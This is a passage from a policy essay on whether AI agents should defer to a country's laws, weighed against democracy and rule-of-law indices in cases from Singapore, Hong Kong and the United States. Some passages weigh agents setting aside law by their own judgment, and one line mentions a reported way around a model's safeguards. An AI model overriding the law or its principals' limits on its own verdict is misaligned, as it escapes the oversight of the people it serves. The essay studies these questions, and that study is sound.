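Under the World Justice Project's definitions, a well-run monarchy need not lose many points for having a hereditary ruler who takes office by the prescribed procedure. The sub-factor on the transfer of power measures whether officials are "elected or appointed" in line with the constitution, and it considers the integrity of elections only where elections take place. Freedom House treats the lack of a competitive national election as a large loss of political rights in itself.

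Both indices can be right, since one mostly describes how officials apply the law and the other gives half its weight to who holds power. More accurate measurement wouldn't settle which to use, because a provider that accepts the procedural reasons for deference has reason to prefer the first, while one that relies on democratic legitimacy has reason to prefer the second.

The indices disagree about rights as well as elections. Freedom House gives Hong Kong three more points than Singapore for civil liberties, while V-Dem's liberal component is far lower for Hong Kong (0.47) than for Singapore (0.77). The two measures cover different things. Freedom House's includes free expression and association, which V-Dem counts in its electoral index instead, and V-Dem's includes the legislature's power over the executive. A provider comparing how well the two cities protect rights would therefore get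 a different answer from each measure.

### The dual state

Choosing the right index would not solve a provider's deeper problem, because the index scores a whole country and an agent has to decide whether to respect a particular law.

Ernst Fraenkel, a German Jewish labour lawyer, kept defending clients in Berlin courts under the Nazis until he fled in 1938. In *The Dual State* (1941), he argued that Germany had two systems of government at once. In the "normative state", courts enforced contracts, protected property and applied statutes much as before, because a private economy needs predictable rules. In the "prerogative state", the party and the secret police did whatever they judged useful, and no court could review their actions.

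Fraenkel thought the political authorities controlled the border between the two systems. They decided which matters were political, so ordinary law applied only as long as they left a matter alone. For example, German courts let the police suppress church groups under an emergency decree against Communist violence, on the theory that the groups might indirectly help Communism. Jews gradually lost the protection of ordinary law even in private disputes over jobs and leases.

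An average score for such a country would understate how well its courts treat a merchant suing over a late delivery and greatly overstate how well they treat a dissident.

The comparison with Nazi Germany is useful only for the structure of the legal system, since nothing in Singapore, Hong Kong or the Emirates resembles its violence. The legal scholar Jothie Rajah applied that structure to Singapore in *Authoritarian Rule of Law* (2012), arguing that the state matches Western standards in commercial law while using legislation to restrict political rights. In the Emirates the division is partly geographical. Dubai's financial centre has its own English-language courts, where foreign judges decide civil and commercial cases under common-law rules. Criminal cases go to the state's other courts. In July 2024 one of these, in Abu Dhabi, sentenced 43 people to life imprisonment after a mass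 trial of government critics. As the Emirates become a major site for AI data centres, many companies will deal with the financial centre's courts but few with the criminal courts.

### Two requests in Singapore

Suppose the newspaper is in Singapore and is suing its printer over a spoiled edition. The newspaper's agent collects the emails that court rules require each side to disclose, and finds one in which an editor approved the faulty pages. The editor tells the agent to leave it out.

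The case for deference is strong here because the disclosure rule binds both sides, the judge has no stake in the result, and each party can rely on the other's documents only if both follow the rule. Singapore's leaders take pride in this part of the system. AsiaOne's *Survival, trust and ‘the sanctity of contracts’* (2026) reports a November speech in which K. Shanmugam, a senior minister, said that the rule of law had helped to attract foreign investment. Under Rule W, the agent discloses the email because the law requires it. Under Rules F and V, it would give the disclosure rule no weight as law and would have to rely on its general commitment to honesty.

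The second request concerns the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, which Shanmugam took through parliament. If the newspaper reports that a ministry hid the cost of a building project, any minister can order it to publish a notice beside the article saying the report is false. The minister must consider the report false and believe that a response is in the public interest. The article stays online. The paper can appeal to the High Court only after asking the minister to withdraw the order, and it normally has to display the notice in the meantime. Refusing to comply is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to 500,000 Singapore dollars for a company and up to a year in prison for an individual.

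On appeal, the court can set the order aside if the statement was true, was not a statement of fact or did not come from the paper, or if compliance is technically impossible. The minister's misjudging the public interest is not one of these grounds, so the appeal is a real but narrow check. In 2021 Singapore's highest court upheld most of the orders before it, but set aside part of one against an opposition party.

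If the editor believes the report is true and tells the agent not to post the notice, Rule W gives the agent a reason to post it anyway. But the law lets a minister label criticism of the government false before any judge has reviewed it, and many of the early orders went to opposition politicians and critics. A score of 0.78 is good evidence about the judge who will hear the appeal, but no evidence that the minister's first decision deserves respect.

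Kazeev and Phan's distinction between omission and compelled falsehood is more useful here than any of the three rules. An agent could post a notice that plainly attributes the claim to the ministry, because that would be accurate, but it could not honestly write in the newspaper's own voice that the report was false.

Fraenkel's account fits Singapore only in part, because politically sensitive cases there follow rules, though the rules give ministers wide discretion. The correction order, for example, has a statutory basis, a procedure and an appeal. In CNA's *Singapore's rule of law balances individual rights with collective needs* (2026), Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon describes the courts' task as respecting the government's mandate on complex policy while keeping executive power within legal bounds. Lum reports that the World Justice Project found that judicial limits on government did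 not weaken in Singapore in 2026, as they did in many countries, but that civic freedoms shrank.

### Two requests in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, the newspaper's agent prepares the company's annual return, which a private company must file within 42 days of the anniversary of its incorporation. The owner asks the agent to keep listing a director who has resigned, because the director's name impresses lenders. The law against false filings protects anyone who does business with the company, and a registry is useful only if everyone files accurately. Rule W produces the better result here, as it does in the contract case.

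Then the national security police demand files that would identify a source who had urged foreign politicians to sanction Hong Kong. The national security law that Beijing imposed on the city in June 2020 changes the procedure in several ways. The chief executive, who heads the government, chooses which judges may hear national security cases. The justice secretary can replace the jury with three judges. A judge must refuse bail unless there are sufficient grounds to believe that the defendant will not endanger national security again. The chief executive's certificate on whether an act involves national security binds the court.

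Protection for journalists is also weak. In 2022 Hong Kong's courts allowed the police to search journalistic material on the phones of Jimmy Lai, founder of the newspaper *Apple Daily*. The courts convicted him in December 2025 of colluding with foreign forces and publishing seditious material, and sentenced him to 20 years in prison the following February. The Hong Kong government rejects criticism of the case by the United States and other countries in *譴責所謂中國人權狀況聯合聲明* (Information Services Department, 2026). It insists that the court decided strictly on the evidence and the law, and points out that Lai chose not to appeal. That choice is weak evidence of a fair trial, because a defendant may also give up an appeal he expects to lose.

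Hong Kong's courts do sometimes rule against the government in this area. In March 2025 the Court of Final Appeal, the city's highest court, unanimously quashed the convictions of three organisers of its Tiananmen vigils who had refused a police demand for information about their group, because the prosecution had blacked out so much of its evidence that the three could not have a fair trial. By then they had served their sentences. An agent that treated every such demand as legitimate would have handed over the information when the police demanded it.

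Two other episodes match Fraenkel's claim that political authorities control the border between the two systems. In 2021 the security secretary froze the bank accounts of *Apple Daily*'s companies, which until then had been governed by ordinary company and banking law. The paper couldn't pay its staff and closed within days. In late 2022 the Court of Final Appeal let stand a decision allowing Lai to hire a British barrister. The government then asked Beijing to intervene, and China's legislature ruled that such questions need a certificate from the chief executive. Without one, a national security committee decides, and no court can review its decision.

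Rule W does not account for any of this. Because Hong Kong scores 0.72, the agent would treat the demand for the source's name the same way as the annual return. Rules F and V avoid that error, but they also give the law on annual returns no weight.

### The foreign judges on Hong Kong's highest court

The foreign judges on Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal know the city's courts far better than survey respondents usually can. Hong Kong's constitution lets the court invite judges from other common-law jurisdictions, and one of them has usually joined the four local judges on a case. Most are retired judges from Britain and Australia. They began leaving in 2020, when the Australian James Spigelman resigned over the national security law. In 2022 two serving British judges, Lord Reed and Lord Hodge, left because staying would appear to endorse a government that had abandoned political freedom.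 Most of the retired judges stayed until 2024.

| Judge | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Collins (Britain) | resigned, June 2024 | the political situation, though he had full confidence in the court and its independence |
| Lord Sumption (Britain) | resigned, June 2024 | the courts could no longer uphold the rule of law in politically sensitive cases |
| Beverley McLachlin (Canada) | left at the end of her term, July 2024 | more time with her family; she still had confidence in the court |
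| Lord Phillips (Britain) | left at the end of his term, September 2024 | personal reasons |
| Robert French (Australia) | resigned, 2025 | the foreign judges' role had become "increasingly anachronistic and arguably cosmetic" |
| Lord Neuberger (Britain) | stayed in 2024 | he could still do some good, and leaving might do harm |

Sumption's change of mind is the most informative, because in 2021 he had publicly argued against calls for British judges to leave. By June 2024 a court had convicted 14 democracy activists of conspiring to commit subversion by planning to win a legislative majority and vote down the budget. Sumption wrote in the *Financial Times* that the rule of law was "profoundly compromised in any area about which the government feels strongly". He blamed the security legislation, Beijing's power to override decisions and an oppressive political climate, and did not accuse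 his colleagues of dishonesty. The Hong Kong government denied that its courts were under any political pressure.

Neuberger stayed, and two months later joined a unanimous decision upholding the convictions of Lai and six other activists over a peaceful march in 2019. After criticism of that ruling, he stepped down as chair of an international panel of lawyers on media freedom, saying that attention to his role in Hong Kong was distracting from the panel's work. James Allsop of Australia joined the court in 2024, and William Young of New Zealand joined in 2025.

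These judges had read the same statutes and worked with the same colleagues. Collins and Sumption resigned on the same day, but Collins expressed full confidence in the court, while Sumption soon warned that it could not do its job in political cases. Much of the judges' disagreement was about what a foreign judge's presence achieves or endorses, which no index measures. But they also disagreed about how much a court's good work in ordinary cases should count when it is under pressure in others, and a single score has to give that work a fixed weight. Since these well-informed judges could not agree, a provider should not treat Hong Kong's score of 0.72 as settling whether its law deserves deference.

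### Sorting laws instead of countries

The agent could address this by considering each law separately, following Hong Kong's rules on annual returns and giving no weight to its rules on sedition. But the model, or the company that trains it, would then be making the judgement that a score was meant to replace.

A provider could recover part of the distinction by using different scores for different kinds of law. For example, its agents could defer to commercial and administrative law wherever V-Dem's liberal component is at least 0.70 (a cutoff as arbitrary as any other), and to laws on speech, protest and national security only if the Electoral Democracy Index is also above 0.50.

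| Request | Rule W | Rules F and V | Two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: disclose the email | defers | does not defer | defers |
| Singapore: post the correction notice | defers | does not defer | does not defer |
| Hong Kong: file an accurate return | defers | does not defer | does not defer |
| Hong Kong: identify the source | defers | does not defer | does not defer |

The two-part rule separates the Singaporean requests correctly but fails on Hong Kong's annual return. Hong Kong's liberal component score is only 0.47, partly because it reflects civil liberties and the legislature's weakness, which matter little to a company registry. The World Justice Project's civil justice and regulatory enforcement factors would suit ordinary business better. In 2026 Hong Kong's rank was unchanged for civil justice and almost unchanged for regulatory enforcement, as Hong Kong's Information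 Services Department reports, while its ranks for criminal justice and fundamental rights fell. A provider could use the first two factors for commercial matters and the last two for demands that could send someone to prison.

Someone would still have to decide which kind of law a request involves. That is easier than judging whether every law is just, but the statute's title is a poor guide, because a government can use any kind of law to pursue a critic. It would be safer to apply the stricter test whenever compliance could expose a person to punishment for what they said, published or organised. The stricter test would then apply to the demand for the newspaper's source, whether the police relied on a security law or a rule about company records.

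This test would also miss some cases. In May 2025 the Hong Kong Journalists Association said that the tax authority was making unfounded demands on several independent news outlets and their staff. The authority replied that it treats all taxpayers alike. An agent that keeps the accounts of such an outlet would see a routine letter about unpaid tax. It could not tell from the letter, or from any of the city's scores, whether the tax office had written because of the accounts or because of the journalism.

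## The United States in the 2025 and 2026 ratings

The indices' ratings of the United States differ because V-Dem's scores for the country fell steeply in a single year, while the other indices' scores fell only a little. Their ratings of Singapore and Hong Kong differ for another reason, which is that the indices give elections different weight. Several of the leading AI providers are American, which complicates the US case because they have to obey US law whatever the country's rating.

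### The figures

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a 68% interval of 0.51 to 0.62. It now ranks 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem calculates that the drop was about three times the next-largest that year, and by far the largest for the United States since the data begin in 1789. Of the 25,464 country-years in the dataset, only 36 had a larger one-year fall. The largest was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940. The 2025 US score is back in the range of its scores in the 1960s and 1970s.

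*Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), an article on Verfassungsblog, a German site about constitutional law, notes that V-Dem also now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in fifty years.

| Index | Previous rating | Latest rating | Latest class or rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 | electoral democracy; 51st of 179 |
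| V-Dem, Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 | 46th of 179 |
| Freedom House, out of 100 | 84 | 81 | Free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, out of 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | flawed democracy |
| World Justice Project | 27th | 30th (score down 1.8%) | 30th of 143 |

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company owned by the publisher of *The Economist*, calls a country a full democracy only if it scores above 8. The United States has scored below 8 since 2016.

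The United States' World Justice Project score has fallen slowly. The project's *In the US, Weakened Rule of Law Persists* (2023) describes four years of decline, a strong recovery in 2022 and another fall in 2023. Its *United States Rule of Law Index 2024* (2024) reports that the score slipped again in 2024, although the country stayed 26th. The score then fell 2.8% in 2025, and Libertad Digital reports a further fall of 1.8% in 2026. The United States ranked 27th in 2025, so it scored at least as high as Cyprus, which ranked 30th with 0.67, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus moves up a place to 30th in world rule of law* (2025). The US score for 2026 should therefore be 0.65 or higher.

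International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, tracks 30 aspects of American democracy. Its *Global Democracy Report* (2026), released in September, reports that nearly half were at their lowest since 1975, including judicial independence, access to justice and freedom of the press. International IDEA takes much of its data from V-Dem, so this is weaker confirmation of V-Dem's result than it seems. A country's worst result in fifty years can also be good by world standards.

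### What fell, and what couldn't

V-Dem's ratings fell most for restraints on the president, the rule of law, individual liberties and free expression. For example, experts gave much lower ratings for whether Congress would investigate illegal conduct by the executive, whether other bodies would do so, and how free the media were from government censorship. Ratings for freedom of association and the right to vote changed little or not at all.

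Under V-Dem's formula, an electoral score of 0.74 and an overall score of 0.57 imply a liberal component of about 0.74, down from about 0.89 the year before. If only the electoral score or only the liberal component had fallen, the overall score would have been roughly 0.65. The fall in the liberal component is enough to explain why the United States is no longer classed as a liberal democracy, because V-Dem requires a score above 0.8 on that component. The United States is now level with Greece on the liberal component and slightly below Singapore, which has 0.77.

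V-Dem's experts assess elections only in years when a country holds them, so for the 2025 scores V-Dem reused its ratings of how well the United States ran the 2024 election. V-Dem points out that this limited how far the electoral index could fall. Experts can next rate a national election for 2026, after the midterms on 3 November, and V-Dem will publish those ratings in March 2027.

On the latest available ratings, American voters could still replace the people who write their laws, so the democratic reason for deference mostly holds. The procedural reason is weaker because it depends on courts and officials restraining the government. But one indicator behind the fall may reflect party control more than institutions, since Congress tends to investigate a president less when his own party holds both chambers, as Republicans did in 2025.

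The World Justice Project's results show a similar but milder pattern. *The United States Ranks 27 out of 143* (2025) places the country 20th for open government and 24th for absence of corruption, but 36th for constraints on government powers, 37th for criminal justice and 42nd for fundamental rights. The last three factors are the most relevant to the newspaper's source, and the United States ranks lower on each of them than it does overall. In 2025, judicial limits on the executive weakened, and political interference in civil and criminal justice increased.

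### One country, many verdicts

Agents following Rule W or Rule F would still defer to US law, but those following Rule V would have stopped in March 2026. If a provider lowered Rule V's threshold by one class to include electoral democracies, its agents would immediately defer to US law again. The table adds several other tests a provider might reasonably have chosen.

| Test for deference | Previous rating | Latest rating |
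|---|---|---|
| Rule W: World Justice Project score of at least 0.50 | passes | passes |
| Rule F: Freedom House status "Free" | passes | passes |
| Rule V: V-Dem class "liberal democracy" | passes | fails |
| Rule V lowered to "electoral democracy" | passes | passes |
| Liberal Democracy Index of at least 0.50 | passes | passes |
| Liberal Democracy Index of at least 0.60 | passes | fails |
| Top 50 on the Liberal Democracy Index | passes | fails |
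| Top 50 on the Electoral Democracy Index | passes | passes |
| Economist Intelligence Unit "full democracy" | fails | fails |

The United States ranked 51st on the liberal index. A provider's decision on whether its agents should defer to US law would have changed between the two years with a cutoff on that index anywhere from 0.58 to 0.75, but not with a lower one.

The other two rules leave far more room for decline. Under Freedom House's bands, any country with a total of 78 or more is Free, regardless of how its points are split between political rights and civil liberties. If American scores for the two stay fairly even, the total could fall to 73 without a change of status. Under Rule W, if the US score of 0.66 kept falling at the 2025 rate of 2.8% a year, it would take about ten years to drop below 0.50, and a provider using the rule would be committed to deferring to US law throughout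 that time.

Suppose the newspaper is in Ohio and federal prosecutors demand the name of its source. In April 2025, the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had mostly kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. The statutes and nearly all the judges stayed the same, and the newspaper can still ask a judge with life tenure to reject the demand. Rule V gives the demand no weight as law, and Rules W and F give it the same weight as they would have in 2024. Neither result reflects that prosecutors became more willing to make such demands while the newspaper kept its right to a hearing.

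### Was the downgrade fair?

Verfassungsblog defends the downgrade with a long list of events from the first year of Donald Trump's second term, including sending the National Guard into cities to suppress protests, deporting foreign students for what they had said, restricting reporters at the Pentagon and imposing sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. Congress did little to resist. The Supreme Court ended lower courts' power to block a policy nationwide and let several contested policies take effect while lawsuits continued. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founder, said Trump had suppressed democratic institutions as far in one year as Viktor Orbán had in about four in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had in about ten in Turkey.

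These events are public and easy to check, so the fall is probably not just a change of mood among V-Dem's experts. Lindberg's comparison is weaker evidence because it relies on V-Dem's own assessments of all the countries involved. V-Dem's annual report also calls the speed of the decline "unprecedented in modern history", which is a stronger claim than that of its Steering Committee, which counts 36 larger falls. Some of those followed wars and coups, so the phrase may refer only to declines under elected leaders.

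Critics can answer that V-Dem is the outlier. Its liberal index fell by 24% of its previous value, compared with less than 4% for Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and the World Justice Project. Much of this difference comes from the formulas. V-Dem multiplies its components, so simultaneous falls compound, while the World Justice Project averages eight factors, several of which have little to do with presidential power. The gap is therefore weak evidence that V-Dem's experts exaggerated, but it shows that the measured size of the US decline depends heavily on how an index combines its components.

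A better argument for the critics is that judges have continued to rule against the administration. Even Verfassungsblog acknowledges that the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against the president, most recently over tariffs. A government that had captured its courts would not normally lose a case about one of its main economic policies. Defenders can reply that a president who wins most emergency appeals has less to fear from an occasional loss, but that is a stronger reason to lower the country's score than to treat American law as unworthy of respect.

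V-Dem's liberal index treats the loss of independent checks as a loss of democracy, but supporters of a strong presidency consider some of it a democratic gain. They argue that a president who takes control of agencies and dismisses officials makes the executive branch answer to voters, because only he and the vice-president were elected. This disagreement is partly about values, so better data would not resolve it. The supporters' argument does less to defend deporting students for their opinions, which restricts speech under any theory of the presidency.

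Critics can also cite Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, who found that American political scientists' views of their country's democracy overlap with those of Democratic voters.

Even someone who accepts V-Dem's scores has reason to hesitate over Rule V, because a national score can't distinguish laws that maintain an injustice from laws that dismantle it. If the United States last fell short of liberal democracy about fifty years ago, an agent following the rule in 1964 would probably have given no weight to that year's Civil Rights Act as law. The country's low ratings in that period partly reflected the exclusion of Black citizens from voting in the South, which federal law was beginning to end.

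### Scores that arrive late

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and V-Dem released its report on that year on 17 March 2026. For almost fourteen months, an agent following Rule V would have relied on a rating from before the change of government. It would then rely on the December 2025 rating until March 2027, so nothing that happened in 2026 could affect whether it defers before then. The same delay applies to improvements. If the restraints on the president recovered in January 2027, agents would not resume deferring until March 2028.

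The World Justice Project surveys its experts between February and June, so its October 2025 edition covered the administration's first months and came out almost five months before V-Dem's report. It was the first index to reflect that period, but its US score fell by only 2.8%, the smallest change among the indices. V-Dem is faster to cover events in the second half of a year. It can include the November 2026 midterms in March 2027, but the World Justice Project can't do so until October 2027.

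Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) reviews eight areas every quarter. For July to October 2026, it marked one as stable, five as under pressure and two as a serious concern. A provider that used the tracker would learn about changes months earlier, but only for the United States. American law would then have more chances to fail a review than Hungarian or Indian law, which would be reviewed only once a year.

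### What steadier rules would cost

A provider could average a country's scores over two years so that a single bad year counted for less and the country had time to correct itself. The United States averaged 0.66 on the Liberal Democracy Index for 2024 and 2025. With a cutoff of 0.60, it would have kept deference in March 2026 but would lose it in March 2027 unless its score for 2026 rose to at least 0.63.

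Averaging also protects governments that have just become much worse. If a coup cuts a country's score from 0.70 to 0.35, its two-year average is about 0.53. With a threshold of 0.50, the agents would keep deferring for another year to decrees from the people who staged the coup. Averaging doesn't work for Rule V, because V-Dem's classes are categories and have no mean.

Requiring two failures in a row does work with classes. The United States failed Rule V for the first time in March 2026, so if it failed again, agents would stop deferring in March 2027 at the earliest, 26 months after the change of government. That delay is reasonable if the first failure was a mistake, but long if it was correct. If a country's new rulers began jailing journalists in January of their first year, the newspaper's agent might hand over sources for more than two years before the rule changed its behaviour.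 A provider could limit the damage by requiring two failures only when a country falls by one class, and acting immediately when it falls by two.

Using the edge of the credible interval would not add delay. If agents stopped deferring only when the whole interval was below the threshold, the United States would pass at 0.60, because its interval reaches 0.62, and fail at 0.65. Under a stricter rule, if agents deferred only when the whole interval was above the threshold, it would pass at 0.50 and fail at 0.55.

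The generous version favours countries whose scores are less certain. Two countries might both score 0.57, one with an interval of 0.54 to 0.60 and the other with 0.50 to 0.64. If the line were 0.62, agents would defer only to the second country's laws, because less is known about that country. Intervals are wider where few experts answer, so a government could gain deference for its laws by frightening experts into silence. The strict version removes this reward, but it penalises small countries that few academics study.

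Any of the three remedies would have kept American law above a threshold of 0.60 in 2026. All three are defensible, and a provider could have adopted any of them in 2024 without raising suspicion. An American company that first adopted averaging in April 2026 would have more trouble justifying it, because the change could appear designed to keep American law above the threshold.

### When the provider's own country fails

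In 2026 the US government used its legal powers against Anthropic twice, once over how the military could use the company's models and once over who could access them.

The first dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

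In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage military systems. The label restricts the use of a company's products in defence work. Anthropic sued, calling the designation illegal retaliation for its views. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered that case.

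The government argued that the law of an elected government should set the limits, rather than a company's values, which is close to the case for law-following AI. Anthropic replied that the law left out something important, a common objection to relying on law alone. The lawsuits are also relevant to the country's score. A company under attack by its own government could go before independent judges and win at least a temporary order, which is good evidence that the procedural reason for deferring to American law still has some force. An agent following Rule V would have stopped giving that law weight in the same month.

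The second dispute began on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The government directed the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running.

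Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it a detailed written explanation of its position. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tested Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign body had access by then. In November Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as successors to the two models.

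Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it within the day. No rating could have changed that, because the company's staff, offices and most of its executives are within reach of American courts. The directive also affected users in other countries. Denmark ranks first in the world for the rule of law, according to the World Justice Project, but a Danish newspaper whose agent ran on Fable 5 lost that agent regardless of Danish law.

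A provider that uses Rule V could exempt its home country and explain the exemption as a legal necessity, but that necessity justifies only the company's own obedience. It doesn't show that an agent helping a customer in Ohio should respect American law when the same rule denies that respect to Singapore's law. Singapore's government could reasonably object that its liberal component of 0.77 was too low while the United States' 0.74 was high enough.

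Lowering the threshold until the home country passes would have the same effect but would be less candid. A provider that adopted Rule V in 2025 and extended it to electoral democracies in spring 2026 might have good reasons, since the original rule also excludes Canada and Britain, but those countries' exclusion would not have prompted the change.

The provider could instead apply the rule only to its agents and keep obeying the government itself. Its agents in the United States would then judge requests on their merits and give American law no weight of its own, while the company complied with every valid order. These policies are logically consistent, but an agent that helped a customer break a federal law could expose both the customer and the provider to prosecution, so the company's lawyers would probably insist on restrictions that restored most of the deference the rule had removed.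 A government that had designated a supplier a security risk over two usage restrictions would also be unlikely to ignore a public statement that the supplier's agents no longer defer to its laws.

Any workable version would therefore have to separate a country's result from how the provider acts on it. The provider could publish its home country's result under the same test it applies to other countries, and state which parts of that result it can't legally act on. Customers would at least know that the agent's compliance with American law was partly compelled. The provider would have to commit to this before its home country failed the test, because afterwards any wording it chose would hurt it politically.

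The severity of the conflict depends on where the provider is based. A Chinese company faces it under both Rule F and Rule V, and has less chance of challenging its government in court. A French company could apply Rule V at home today without conflict, although France is one of nine liberal democracies that V-Dem says may belong one class lower.

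## When scores decide money: US aid eligibility and the World Bank's Doing Business ranking

Other institutions have already attached consequences to country scores, as a provider would if it tied its agents' conduct to them. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, has used scorecards to choose its partners since 2004. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking did not determine funding, but investors and newspapers followed it so closely that governments competed to climb it. MCC ran into trouble because it applied strict cutoffs to imprecise data, and the Bank did because its own managers had reasons to want particular results.

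### The aid scorecard

MCC's main grants, called compacts, run for five years and can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. President George W. Bush proposed the agency in 2002 to work with governments that ruled justly, invested in their people and encouraged economic freedom, and he wanted objective criteria to identify them. The agency relied on outside data partly to keep foreign policy out of the choice of countries.

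The scorecard has 22 indicators, according to MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). MCC sorts countries into three income groups, the richest of which has an upper limit of $7,855 in national income per person. On most indicators, a country passes if it beats its group's median, so about half the group always fails. Three indicators use fixed thresholds instead.

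| Indicator | Line | Source | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Freedom | above 25 out of 60 | World Bank's Voice and Accountability measure | yes |
| Government Accountability | above 17 out of 40 | TRACE, which rates bribery risk, and the Bertelsmann Transformation Index | this or Control of Corruption |
| Control of Corruption | above the group's median | World Bank composite of up to 24 sources | this or Government Accountability |
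| Inflation | 15% or less | consumer prices | no |
| The other 18 | better than the group's median | various | no |
| **All 22 together** | **at least 11 passes** | | **yes** |

Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties used to be separate indicators, and a country had to pass at least one of them. MCC dropped both in autumn 2025, and the scores now count only as two of the many inputs to the World Bank's Voice and Accountability measure. In its guide to the indicators, MCC (2025) lists two other Freedom House reports among the possible sources for Control of Corruption, along with data from the World Justice Project and V-Dem.

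MCC kept the old pass marks of 17 and 25 and converted the new data to the old scales. For Personal Freedom, it multiplies the World Bank's estimate, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, by 16.16 and adds 37.24. A country therefore scores above the pass mark of 25 if the Bank's estimate is above roughly −0.76, which is not a natural boundary in the Bank's data.

The Government Accountability score averages two converted scores, one from Bertelsmann and one from TRACE. A country with 5 out of 10 from Bertelsmann and a bribery risk of 60 out of 100 from TRACE gets 17.1 and passes. If TRACE raised the risk to 61, the country would get 16.8 and fail.

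The scores are also old by the time MCC's board uses them. The World Bank data on the 2026 scorecard, used in December 2025, mostly describe 2023. Partly for this reason, a pass doesn't guarantee a grant. The board also weighs recent events, the available funds and opportunities for American business. Still, most of the countries it has chosen had passed.

### Kosovo and Mongolia fall below the line

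A country usually needs two to four years to prepare a compact, and the board has generally had to reselect the country each year. In autumn 2016, Kosovo and Mongolia were both preparing compacts when they fell below the median on Control of Corruption, an indicator every country then had to pass. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, examined the data before the board met.

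Kosovo's score combined nine sources, and eight of them gave the country the same rating as the year before. In the ninth, the Gallup World Poll, more Kosovars said that corruption was widespread. Even after the dip, the score was higher than in almost any other year since independence in 2008. Mongolia's score had hardly changed and would have passed against the previous year's median. The median rose because some better-rated countries had joined Mongolia's income group and some worse-rated ones had left.

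That December, the board let Mongolia continue and moved Kosovo to a much smaller grant, according to the Center for Global Development's *Accounting for the Corruption that Counts at the MCC* (2016). MCC cited the direction of Kosovo's score among its reasons. But short trends in noisy data can easily reverse. Sierra Leone's corruption score trended downward from 2010 to 2014, but upward when the period was moved forward by one year.

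Sierra Leone and Benin had both lost their eligibility in December 2013. MCC had found no sign that either country's policies had got worse, and Igoe (2013) attributed their failing scores to probable "statistical noise". Benin regained eligibility a year later, but the interruption delayed its compact.

The Center for Global Development's *MCC Has a Corruption Problem* (2017) reports that the margins of error overlap for every country from the 32nd to the 77th percentile. About half of the candidates were therefore statistically indistinguishable from the median, yet some passed and others failed. Kenny's *Hating on the MCC's Corruption Hard Hurdle* (2014) compares this to an employer giving a worker a watch that may be ten minutes wrong, then firing the worker for arriving a minute late.

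The 2017 article suggests a remedy that a provider could copy. A country that has already qualified would still pass as long as its score stayed within the margin of error of its score in the year it was selected. Because that starting score is fixed, a slow decline would eventually count, whereas it might never count under a rule based only on year-to-year changes.

The article rejects a "three strikes" rule, under which only a third consecutive failure would count, because MCC would have a reason to rush a compact through before the third result. A provider that waited for two failures would have a similar reason to act early, for example by signing long contracts in a country after the first failure.

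### A new test and its first beneficiaries

Saldinger (2025) reported in *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* that the new scorecard loosened key criteria, notably the strict corruption rule that critics had opposed. A country below the median on Control of Corruption can now qualify through Government Accountability instead.

Charles Kenny had argued against the old corruption rule for years, but he disliked the new rule too. In the Center for Global Development's *The Millennium Challenge Corporation's New Country Scorecards Discriminate Against Development Impact*, he identifies nine countries that pass the new scorecard but would have failed under the old rule, including Ecuador, Bolivia, Thailand and Ukraine. In December 2025, MCC's board picked Ecuador for the year's only new compact and Bolivia for a smaller programme. Its *Report on the Selection of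 Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites Ecuador's strong scorecard, its willingness to reform and the value of partnerships in the Western Hemisphere.

The change addressed a criticism that experts had made for a decade, which is enough to explain it without politics. But MCC's one new compact partner passed a test it would have failed under the previous rule, and an outsider can't tell how much that influenced the change.

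Kenny objects that fixed thresholds favour richer countries, because Voice and Accountability scores tend to rise with income. In MCC's richest group, 62% of countries pass the scorecard, compared with 33% in the poorest. Comparing countries with others of similar income makes sense for aid, which is supposed to reward governments that do well with what they have. Such comparisons, like rankings, make less sense for deciding whether to defer to a country's laws, because an unfair trial is just as unfair when other countries' courts are also bad.

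MCC still operates after the cuts to American aid, but with a smaller budget and a different emphasis. Congress gave it $830 million for 2026, and the administration requested $609 million for 2027. MCC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes an "America First lens" for selecting countries. The agency has abandoned agreements with ten countries, including Malawi, which Freedom House raised to Free in 2026. It still signs new agreements, such as a $60 million energy grant to the Philippines (Magsaysay, *Philippines secures $60-million U.S. energy grant*, 2026).

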